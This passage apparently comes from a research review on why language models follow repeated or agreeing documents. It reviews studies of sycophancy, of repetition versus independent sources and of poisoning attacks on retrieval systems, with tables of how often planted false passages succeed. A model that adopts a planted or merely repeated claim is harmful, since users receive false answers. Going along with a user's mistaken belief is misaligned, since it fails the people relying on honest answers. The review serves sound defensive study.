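In the bridge example, a reader who is 90% sure of 1931 needs four reports for 1947 to change its mind, but it would need only two if it kept 0.4 of its prior log-odds. Models discounted their priors more when the message came from a tool than when it came from the user. In the tool format w ranged from 0.00 to 0.44, and in the user format from 0.30 to 0.85. Retrieved documents are neither, but they are probably more like tool output.

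The findings on repeated evidence support the view more. When a prompt repeated one wrong tool result eight times, the total shift towards the wrong value was between 18% smaller and 27% larger than after a single result, depending on the model. If the models had treated the repeats as independent, the shift would have been eight times as large. So these models largely discounted identical repeats, as sound reasoning requires.

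However, the first message accounted for most of the possible effect. It moved the log-odds by 14.6 to 42.7 on average, and even a shift of 14.6 multiplies the odds by about two million. A shift that large would be justified only if the tool were right more than 99.9% of the time, even if its mistakes were spread evenly over a thousand wrong values. A calculator may well be that reliable, but few web pages are. The flat response to repeats may also reflect a limit on how far a model's scores can move, rather than the model detecting that the messages were the same.

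A second message that differed from the first but agreed with it had an additional effect, though a smaller one than the first. Across the nine models, the combined shift fell short of the sum of the two separate shifts by 39% to 71% of the first shift. That would be reasonable if the messages shared a source, but too cautious if they did not. Kawada and Kellis attribute the shortfall to w, because the model discounts its state after the first message just as it discounted its original prior. Later messages also carried more weight than earlier ones, which is hard to defend as reasoning because reordering the same evidence adds no information.

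Following agreement is most clearly unsound when a model can check the answer itself. On logic puzzles, where testing a proposed solution is easy, all twelve models adopted solutions that broke the rules in 93% to 100% of trials. Qwen3-32B rejected every one of these solutions when asked to judge them separately, then adopted them all when asked to solve the puzzle. The argument for trusting agreement assumes a reader who cannot check, so it does not justify a model that can check but does not use the result.

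### Agreeing with a user as a kind of updating

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Researchers have usually attributed it to training that rewards approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of it comes from models' general process of revising answers in light of new information, in which they give too much weight to what the user says.

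The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The sentence attributed this claim to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or several independent sources in agreement. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models followed sources that seemed credible far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Whether the user would see the reply made little difference.

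Stronger apparent evidence produced larger changes, as the view predicts. The experiment supports the view only partly, because the prompt asserted that the sources were independent and the researchers did not vary how many of them agreed. It shows that models respond to a description of agreement, which an attacker can write as easily as anyone else.

The study also found that models that were easier to mislead were also easier to correct. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%.

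Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that supported agreement with users and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and other abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A fix that simply makes a model resist agreeing documents may have the same side effect, though the researchers did not test retrieved documents. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of mind is justified, and do not claim that models follow it.

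### An attacker breaks the independence assumption

The obvious objection is that this reasoning fails in the case that matters most, when an attacker plants the documents. Suppose one person writes five documents that give the date as 1947, having chosen that date because it is false. A reader who treats them as five independent reports arrives at 0.96, even though they all come from one author. Reasoning does not seem sound if an attacker can steer it to any conclusion by publishing a few web pages.

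A defender can reply that the objection faults the inputs, not the inference. Shapira and colleagues hold that one should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. Bara strengthens this reply by proving that no method that sees only the reports can always tell replication from independent confirmation. In his example, three analysts study a firm's accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers and predict that it will default, while three others make the same prediction from a single credit-rating report. Both groups could submit the same three texts, yet the first group's agreement deserves much more confidence, so any fixed response to those texts will be wrong for one of the groups.

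The reply works against the charge of bad logic, but it doesn't license treating documents as independent by default. How likely they are to share an author is itself something a sound reader must estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker controls the whole context and fills it with documents for the false date, and a 95% chance that the reports are independent and right 65% of the time. For k documents that all give 1947, starting from even odds:

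odds on 1947 = 0.95 × 0.65ᵏ / (0.95 × 0.35ᵏ + 0.05)

The probability of 1947 is 0.74 with three agreeing documents, 0.67 with five, and 0.20 with ten. It falls because honest reports that are wrong a third of the time should sometimes disagree, so perfect agreement among many of them starts to look arranged. The decline would start later if honest reports were more reliable. But even a small suspicion of an attack lowers the probability with five agreeing documents from 0.96 to 0.67, and a reader who becomes surer with every additional document from the open web is ignoring that possibility.

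## The view that models mistake repetition for support

According to the second explanation, a language model's confidence in a claim depends largely on how often the claim appears in the context, regardless of who makes it. A reader who reasons well would instead consider how many separate reports support the claim. On this view, five agreeing documents persuade the model more than one does because it reads the same answer five times, so an attacker doesn't need to make the documents look independent.

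This explanation and the first predict the same result in most experiments, because a document that repeats a claim usually adds a source as well. Their predictions differ when only one of the two changes. If someone adds a copy without a new source, a sound reader's confidence in the claim should hardly change, while the confidence of a model that responds to repetition should rise about as much as it would for a new report. If someone adds a second source's name to a text already in the context, the sound reader should become somewhat more confident and the model should not. Naphade tested a version of the first case, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested both.

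### Rewordings against different documents

Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, consists of questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and Naphade turned each into a statement and its denial, searched Google for both, and kept the 1,635 questions with at least one page arguing each side. The resulting 15,058 documents, about nine per question, are split almost evenly between Yes and No.

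When four models read all the documents on a question, their answers matched the majority side 68% to 73% of the time. Much of this agreement probably existed before the models read anything, so it isn't all evidence that they followed the majority. Llama 3.1 70B matched the majority on 69% of questions but changed its answer on only 12.1%. If both figures come from the same runs, its answers before reading matched the majority on at least 57% of questions.

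To test the effect of repetition, Naphade drew a random subset of 200 questions and gave each model only documents that opposed its prior answer, in growing numbers up to ten. The documents were different web paragraphs in one condition and machine-written rewordings of a single paragraph in the other. A "flip" is a change from the prior answer to the opposite one. The threshold is the smallest number of documents that produced a flip, averaged over the cases in which one occurred.

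| Model | Flips, different documents | Flips, rewordings | Threshold, different documents | Threshold, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL (probably Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often for the rewordings, by 6.4 to 11.9 percentage points. A reader who weighed the evidence correctly would show the opposite pattern, because any number of rewordings of one paragraph provide only as much evidence as a single report. Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus.

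The thresholds seem to count against this view, since every model needed more rewordings than different documents to change its answer. The flip rates at each number of documents show why. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents flipped more answers when there were only one or two, but rewordings flipped more as the number grew.

The two measures are compatible because the threshold counts only the questions on which the model changed its answer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, different documents flip 60 answers at the first document and none later, while rewordings flip 50 at the first and 20 more at the fourth. The rewordings have both a higher flip rate (70% against 60%) and a higher threshold (1.86 against 1). A higher threshold alongside more flips means that the extra flips came late, as we would expect if the effect of repetition builds up.

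Each flip took at least one document, so Llama's average threshold of 1.27 means that at most 27% of its flips needed more than one of the different documents. For the other three models, the limit is between 34% and 52%. One opposing document was therefore enough for about half of the flips or more in every model, which fits the third explanation better than the second.

### Other reasons the rewordings might lead

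In the rewording condition, the results depend on the quality of a single starting paragraph, and quality varies a lot in GroupQA. The models that labelled its paragraphs rated three quarters of them as weak, mostly for lack of citations or expert testimony. One of the "No" documents on whether diamond mining helps local development is just a bibliography entry. A set of different documents will often include filler like this, while ten rewordings of a good paragraph will all be relevant.

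However, ten rewordings of a poor paragraph will all be poor, so choosing the starting paragraphs at random would not obviously favour either condition. Naphade does not explain how they were chosen. Always starting from the top search result, for example, could have favoured the rewordings.

The results with one document make this less likely. Neither condition contains any repetition there, so a gap must come from the texts themselves, and the different documents were ahead. Rewording may make a text less effective. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) had four small models answer questions from one document, either in its original form or reworded by another model. Accuracy was 2.2 to 5.7 points lower with the reworded version. If GPT-4o's rewordings were also less effective, repetition had a larger effect than the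 final gap suggests, because it first had to make up for that difference.

The supply of documents is a more serious problem. GroupQA averages between four and five documents per side, so most questions don't have ten different documents against the model's answer, whereas a model can write ten rewordings of any document. If both series ran as long as they could, the rewordings had more chances to produce a flip, and the extra flips would have come late. That alone could produce more flips, a higher threshold and a crossover. Naphade reports no correction for this difference in length.

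The sample is also small. With 200 questions per condition, the difference between two such flip rates has a margin of error of about nine points if the conditions are treated as separate samples. The gaps for Llama and Qwen fall within that margin. The real margin is probably narrower because both conditions used the same questions. All four gaps also have the same sign.

GroupQA is therefore decent evidence that adding more rewordings of one paragraph keeps changing a model's answers, which would not happen if the model reasoned soundly. It is much weaker evidence that rewordings persuade a model better than an equal number of different documents.

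### Opposition, order, size and reasoning

Repetition had less effect when Naphade started the context with one document for each answer before adding more. The models switched answers much less often, and additional rewordings soon made little difference. Different documents now had more effect than rewordings on Llama 3.1 70B, though rewordings still sometimes had more effect on the smaller models. Repetition is therefore probably most powerful after a successful attack, when false documents have displaced all the true ones from the context.

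Document order had a small effect on Llama 3.1 70B. With one document on each side, the model was 3.5% more likely to keep its prior answer when the document supporting that answer came first. The much older Llama 2 7B had shown a difference of nearly 50 points in the opposite direction, so language models do not all favor early documents.

Naphade also reports that larger models are harder to move. The documents changed the probability of "Yes" by 0.0074 on average for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference. These figures are supposed to be averages of absolute changes, but they nearly equal the change in each model's average probability, from 0.681 to 0.688 and from 0.551 to 0.629. In that kind of average, rises on some questions cancel falls on others. Naphade fitted a separate curve to ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

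average change = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This gives 0.147 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.119 for one with 70 billion, a drop of about a fifth. Size probably helps a little, but far less than the tenfold comparison implies.

When Naphade asked a model to reason step by step about the evidence after it had answered, the average probability of "Yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. Naphade infers that the reasoning merely justified the answer the model had already given. This test cannot show whether reasoning before answering would have reduced the effect of repetition.

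Models are also bad at identifying which documents influenced their answers. On 200 questions, Llama 3.1 70B had to name the document whose removal would change its answer most. It picked the right one 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. Asking a model whether repetition affected its answer is therefore unlikely to show whether it did.

### Separating the text from the names

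Schuster and colleagues avoided the problem of document quality by repeating texts exactly. They gave models two tables about an invented person, place or product that were identical except for one value. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose a date by answering A or B. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on 7,440 such pairs.

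Each table could carry the name of an invented source, which was a government office, a newspaper, a social media user or a private individual. The researchers measured how much the names changed the answer:

preference for source X over source Y = P(A | table A from X, table B from Y) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when no sources are named, and 60% when table A is attributed to a government office and table B to a social media user, its preference for the government office is 10 points. Subtracting the first probability from the second removes any preference the model has for a particular value. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results to account for models that favour whichever table comes first. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and government ranked first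 overall.

They then set a government table against a social media table and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The last column shows the average shift in preference, in percentage points, from a baseline of one table and one name on each side.

| Support for the social media claim | Tables | Sources named | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users named over one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
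| The same table twice, from one user | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |
| The same table twice, from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim in both arrangements with a repeated table, but the models still favored the government's claim when two users shared one table.

The comparison separates repetition from the number of sources, which increase together in an ordinary majority. Repeating the table without adding a source produced 89% of the shift that came from repeating it under a new name. Attributing the second copy to a different user added less than four points. An experiment that only compared one social media table with two tables from two users would have seemed to show models following a majority, although most of the effect occurred without a second user.

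Part of this could be sound reasoning, because two names over one table might indicate a joint statement, which is weaker evidence than two separate ones. That doesn't explain the case where a single user's table appears twice. Both tables have the same author's name at the top, so a reader can tell that they come from the same account. They also agree in every cell, so the second adds no information.

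Reputation still had some influence. The models mostly favoured a repeated claim with no source over a single claim with one, but repetition had a stronger effect when neither claim had a source.

Schuster and colleagues also instructed the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users' tables, which is appropriate because a second user may deserve some weight. But only Llama 3.1 70B went back to ranking the sources as it had without repetition. An instruction that mentioned only credibility worked slightly less well. Additional training of one small model removed much more of the effect.

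### How far the result extends

The choice between A and B is more restrictive than ordinary question answering, where a model can report that its documents disagree. The four models Naphade tested detected such disagreements about 90% of the time when asked. Schuster and colleagues ran a version with the option "Can't be answered", which most models rarely chose, but that version tested preferences between sources and involved no repetition.

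The effect is probably larger for the invented facts than it would be for familiar ones. The model has no prior about invented facts, and the researchers made sure that both values were plausible, so even a slight influence could decide between them. A false claim about a well-known person would have to overcome what the model learned in training. Questions about obscure matters, or about events after a model's training, are closer to the experiment.

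The models also had to answer without reasoning, and none is recent. Two newer studies suggest that the fault varies widely between models. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports, described where each report came from, and varied whether the reports on one side came from separate observations or a single one. In the most tightly controlled scenarios, this changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but Qwen3.8-27B's by only 0.4.

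GPT-6 Sol also had a low figure, 0.7 points, but that doesn't necessarily mean it ignored independence. In another part of the test, it always sided with the source that had the better record, and a rule that strict may leave no cases where independence could change its answer. Shao and colleagues found a similar spread when they stated the dependence in numbers.

Kawada and Kellis found that successive messages had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which also fits poorly with simple counting. The first message may have left little room for later ones to have an effect. In the experiment with tables, by contrast, the two sides started out nearly balanced, so a second copy could change the answer. If so, repetition matters most when the first statement of a claim leaves the competing answers about equally likely.

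### Repetition without a rival claim

If repetition made a claim more convincing in general, it should help even when no document disagrees. Ross and colleagues tested this with 1,900 questions about fictional events, which the models could answer at most 4% of the time without documents. Each model received one to five documents, each with enough information to answer the question. The documents were exact copies of one document, rewordings of it, or documents from different genres, such as news reports and blogs.

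| Model | One document | Five copies | Five rewordings | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and rewordings made almost no difference, apart from a small gain for the smallest model. Documents from different genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points. This seems to contradict Naphade, but the two experiments test different things. In this one, a wrong answer usually means that the model failed to find or understand the fact, and another copy of a confusing page doesn't make the fact any clearer. In GroupQA, the model has to choose between its own answer and the one in the documents.

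Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity itself. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on 252 questions whose documents never stated the answer in its exact words, accuracy still rose from 41.7% to 64.7%. But much of the gain could come from a single clear document. Encyclopedia-style pages were by far the easiest to use. Gemma 3 12B reached 82.4% accuracy with one such page alone, slightly more than with five genres, though on a somewhat different set of questions. Every set of five genres includes an encyclopedia page, but the five copies are of an encyclopedia page for only about one question in five.

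The result narrows the second explanation. Repeating a claim can lead a model to favor it over a competing claim or over the model's own answer, but it does not make these models better at extracting the claim from the context.

### The illusory truth effect

Both Naphade and Schuster et al. compare their findings to the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino described the effect in 1977. They had students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and repeated some of the statements across sessions. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether true or false.

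The effect is well established, though modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies' tendency to report larger effects. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that ratings kept rising with further exposures.

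Psychologists usually explain the effect by fluency, or how easily a person takes in a statement. Familiar statements are easier to process, and since true statements are often familiar, people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Repetition can also make people like something more or think it more important, which is known as the mere exposure effect. To show that repetition affects judgments of truth in particular, an experiment has to measure liking and importance too.

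Griffin and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in 2023. Repetition raised the model's ratings of truth but not of interest, importance or sentiment. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák repeated the test on four later models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026). Each model played a social media user reading five feeds of four posts, and one post appeared in every feed. In the same context, the model then rated that post and three unseen statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the repeated post.

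| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Only Gemma showed a pattern similar to that of humans, with ratings that rose by a large amount, and most for truth. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, and most for importance, so Bouleimen and colleagues interpret its result as a mere-exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly.

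The experiment compares statements that appeared five times with statements that had not appeared at all, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of a single earlier appearance. An attacker deciding whether to plant one document or five would need to know that difference. The models also rated statements in isolation rather than choosing between conflicting ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were among the models that switched to the repeated table in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, but here their truth ratings rose by very different amounts, so truth ratings are evidently a poor guide to how a model will handle conflicting documents.

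The analogy with people concerns only behaviour. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found the human effect immediately after the first exposure and a day, a week and a month later, so it can depend on traces a statement leaves in memory. A RAG system instead puts all the copies into one context, where the model can compare them word for word. The experiments on models don't measure whether a repeated claim becomes easier for a model to process, or whether any such ease affects its answer.

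## The view that one false document is usually enough

A claim may not become more persuasive as more documents state it, although the two explanations considered so far assume that it does. A single page dating the Veldmoor Bridge to 1947 may be enough to make a model give that year. If so, five such pages would succeed more often than one for reasons unrelated to their agreement.

One reason is displacement, because a false page is more persuasive when the true pages that would contradict it are gone. The other reason is that more pages mean more chances. Some false pages convince a model and others don't. If each of m pages has the same chance p of working, and the chances are independent, then

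P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each false page independently has a 0.5 chance of convincing the model, the chance that at least one does is 0.75 with two pages and 0.97 with five. This calculation doesn't include any effect of agreement between pages, so the result would be the same if the model read each page separately and gave the false answer whenever any page convinced it.

Earlier results make this view plausible. A single false document was enough to ruin GPT-4.1's answers to general health questions, and in Naphade's experiment one opposing document accounted for about half or more of the changed answers.

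### Success by number of false documents

Zou and colleagues tried to write each false text so that the model would give the attacker's answer when that text was the only document in the context. They then tested the model with one to five false texts among the five retrieved. The table shows their results for PaLM 2 and an attacker who knew nothing about the retriever. MS-MARCO is a set of search questions with a collection of web pages. The predicted rows come from the formula above, with p taken from the result for one false text.

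| False texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, measured | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, predicted | 48% | 73% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| HotpotQA, measured | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, predicted | 54% | 79% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| MS-MARCO, measured | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO, predicted | 44% | 69% | 82% | 90% | 94% |

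The formula's predictions for Natural Questions and MS-MARCO are all within five percentage points of the actual results. So are its predictions for all three datasets when the attacker had a copy of the retriever. Only the HotpotQA results in the table differ clearly from the predictions, by up to 15 points. A steep rise from one false text to five therefore doesn't prove that models respond to agreement.

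The close fit doesn't prove the opposite either. The false texts' chances of success on the same question are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has high confidence in an answer will tend to keep that answer whichever false text it is given. Success should therefore rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Another effect may have raised it to the predicted level. Displacement is an obvious candidate, since each added false text left one fewer genuine text in the context.

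Retrieving more texts reduces displacement. Zou and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often once the system retrieved more than five texts, the number they had planted. With 50 retrieved texts, about a tenth of them false, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever and 43% when the attacker did. Planting more than five texts raised these rates. A small minority of false texts can evidently mislead the model often, but their number still matters when the system retrieves this many texts.

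### Attacks that plant a single document

Later attackers set out to succeed with one document, which takes less work to plant and is harder to notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one text per question in a system that retrieves five and answers with GPT-4o-mini. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, also typically planted one document per question. With full access to both the retriever and the model, their attack had success rates on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B that were on average 5%, and up to 25%, higher than those of earlier methods. On models the attacker had not seen, the success rate was at most 57%.

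*DenialRAG* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on displacement. Its single false passage remained effective when the context also held genuine retrieved passages, and moving it among the five positions made little difference. The experimenters always put the passage in the context, so this result does not account for the risk that a retriever would miss it. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), by contrast, the success of another single-document attack varied substantially between retrievers and between models.

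These attacks show that one false document can be enough, but not that one usually is, because their designers worked to make each document as effective as possible, unlike an ordinary page with a wrong date. Even the single passages that Zhou and colleagues edited to support a false answer usually failed to sway GPT-5.6 on questions it could already answer.

### Testing each passage alone

Dahal and Xiong tested whether successful attacks needed more than one false passage. They used the false passages from Zou and colleagues' study on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages per question and Llama-3-8B as the main model. Whenever the model gave the attacker's answer, they ran the question again with no false passages, and then with one false passage at a time.

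| | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer appeared | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| At least one passage sufficed alone | 57 of 60 | 96 of 96 | 60 of 64 | 91 of 92 |

Larger and different models gave similar results. Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's answer on 57 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage and 95 with five, and in all 95 cases at least one passage worked alone. Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer on 80 HotpotQA questions with one passage and 100 with five.

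Removing the false passages usually removed the false answer. With five false passages planted on Natural Questions, 90 of the 92 false answers did not appear in the run without planted passages. Of those 90, 87 disappeared when Dahal and Xiong took out the false passages.

They also built passages meant to work only in combination with a true document already in the collection. These produced the attacker's answer on 27 of 311 questions. In 17 of those cases the planted passage worked alone, and in only 7 did the answer require both documents. This is further evidence that false passages seldom depend on other documents, though the test combined different facts rather than repeating one claim across several documents.

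### Mentioning the false answer and endorsing it

The counts above come from string matching, which also includes outputs that mention the false answer only to reject it. The counts fell when Dahal and Xiong included only the outputs that GPT-4o-mini judged to endorse the false answer.

| Questions out of 100 | String match | Clear endorsement | Clear or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted | 60 | 35 | 44 |
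| HotpotQA, five planted | 96 | 77 | 87 |
| Natural Questions, one planted | 64 | 42 | 53 |
| Natural Questions, five planted | 92 | 59 | 84 |

By this measure, one planted passage was usually not enough on HotpotQA, even counting every undecided case as a success. On Natural Questions, it was enough about half the time at best. The judge seems reliable when it reaches a decision, since it agreed with human reviewers on 64 of 69 clear verdicts about endorsement.

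The change in scoring also affects how much the additional passages appear to add. On HotpotQA, four more passages multiplied the string-match count by 1.6 but more than doubled the number of clear endorsements. On Natural Questions, clear endorsements rose by 17, but the true increase is uncertain because 25 outputs in the five-passage case were undecided. Dahal and Xiong scored the tests of individual passages by string match alone, so the figures of 96 of 96 and 91 of 92 may include passages that led the model only to mention the false answer.

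### Why passing this test is easy

The near-perfect scores seem to settle the matter, but two features of the test make them weak evidence against a consensus effect.

Dahal and Xiong did not retrieve replacements for the passages they removed. With five planted on HotpotQA, false passages filled all five slots in every context, so a passage kept on its own was the only document the model read. The test therefore shows that a false passage can produce the false answer when nothing contradicts it, which is what Zou and colleagues had tried to ensure when they made the passages. It doesn't show that the same passage would have succeeded against true documents. On Natural Questions, a few genuine passages may have remained in the original contexts, but the same problem affects any context that false passages had filled.

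The criterion also gives the attacker five tries, since only one of the five passages has to work. Suppose each passage works on 60% of questions, the rate for a single planted passage on HotpotQA, and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of five works is

1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99

The claim that at least one of five passages works alone is much weaker than the claim that each of them does. Each passage could fail on 40% of questions, and the test would still find a sufficient one almost every time. If each passage worked alone on only 35% of questions, the rate of clear endorsement, the test would still find one 88% of the time. In practice, passages tend to succeed on the same questions, which would lower these figures, while the absence of true documents would raise them.

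The test does rule out one strong version of the consensus view, in which no false passage is enough alone and the model accepts the false answer only because several agree. In almost every success, at least one passage could produce the answer by itself. But a passage that barely persuades the model alone might persuade it firmly, even when other passages contradict it, if four others say the same thing. The test can't detect this because it removes the contradicting passages along with the agreeing ones.

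### How much of the gain is displacement

Dahal and Xiong came closer to separating the two effects when they repeated the HotpotQA attack with ten retrieved passages instead of five, so that five false passages no longer filled the whole context.

| False passages planted | Passages retrieved | Slots left for other passages | Attacker's answer appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 60 of 100 |
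| 1 | 10 | 9 | 59 of 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 78 of 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 96 of 100 |

Success rises from 60 to 78 when the context changes from one false passage and four genuine ones to five of each, which adds four false passages but only one genuine one. Removing the five genuine passages then raises success to 96. About half of the 36-point gain in the original comparison therefore seems to come from removing the genuine passages, and the other half from adding false ones.

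This split is rough. With 100 questions per condition, the two steps have margins of error of about 13 and 9 points, treating the conditions as separate samples. The counts come from string matching, and not every genuine passage contained the right answer. The 18 points that came with more false passages may also reflect more chances for a single passage to work, rather than agreement among them. In 77 of the 78 successes, at least one false passage worked alone, but that test doesn't show it would have worked with the genuine passages present.

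HotpotQA marks the passages that contain the facts needed for each answer. Among contexts with one planted passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 10 of the 21 that kept all of these supporting passages (48%), 31 of the 57 that kept some (54%), and 19 of the 22 that kept none (86%). Questions were not assigned to these groups at random, so those without support may also have been harder for the model. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that whether one false passage suffices depends heavily on what else the model reads.

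### Adding true documents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of true documents on a larger scale. It tested 13 attacks on five sets of questions and on two expanded versions of each, with moderate or large numbers of texts containing the correct answer added. The system retrieved five texts and answered with GPT-4o-mini. In the original Natural Questions collection, the system retrieved only one correct text among the five for most questions when there was no attack, so a false text often had little competition.

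To see how many false texts reached the model, one can use the F1-score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are false (precision) with the share of planted texts that the system retrieved (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the attacker plants one text and the system retrieves five, precision is at most 1/5 and F1 at most 0.33, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* points out. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 1.00, which requires equal numbers of planted and retrieved texts, so they must have planted five per question. This includes their tests of CorruptRAG, where the success rates of 88% and 89% for its two versions on Natural Questions therefore come from five planted documents per question.

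When both numbers are five, F1 is the share of the context that is false. The table lists F1 beside the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues in which the attacker has no knowledge of the retriever.

| Collection | Success, original | Success, moderate expansion | Success, large expansion | False share of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 96%, 48%, 19% |
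| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 100%, 50%, 18% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 93%, 57%, 27% |

The added correct texts also pushed false ones out of the top five, but the success rate fell faster than the number of false texts. On Natural Questions, the moderate expansion halved the false share of the context, from 96% to 48%. A proportional fall would have left a success rate of 31%, and the rate should have stayed above that if one false text were usually enough. It fell to 11%, so the correct texts must have kept the model from giving the false answer in some contexts that still held false texts.

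Differences between attacks in the same benchmark give the one-document view better support. On the moderately expanded Natural Questions collection, one version of CorruptRAG made up 40% of the context and succeeded on 50% of questions, while the attack in the table made up 48% and succeeded on 11%. The content of the false texts must therefore have mattered more than their number. The other version of CorruptRAG filled only 7% of the slots, or about 35 slots across 100 questions, so at most about 35 questions had a false text in the context. The model gave the attacker's answer to 14, a success rate of at least 40% among questions exposed to any false text, despite the additional correct texts.

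Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved texts. On the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks stayed effective however many texts were retrieved, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded collections, retrieving more texts brought in more false ones but also more correct ones, and most attacks did not become more successful. The number of false texts is therefore a poor predictor of an attack's success unless the number of correct texts is also known.

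### Adding false documents beside true ones

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an experiment that added false passages but left most of the correct evidence in place. The target was a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. It uses LightRAG, which retrieves passages and also consults a graph of facts that a language model has extracted from the collection. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers and received 20 passages at a time. The test had 150 questions in two halves, each run three times, with one, three and five false passages per question.

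He counted an attack as successful only if the system answered rather than refused, and the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the required correct values. He also measured disruption, which included every answer missing the correct values, whatever had replaced them.

| False passages per question | Success, first half | Success, second half | Disruption, first half | Disruption, second half |
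|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 10.7% | 40.4% | 33.8% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.1% | 49.3% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% |

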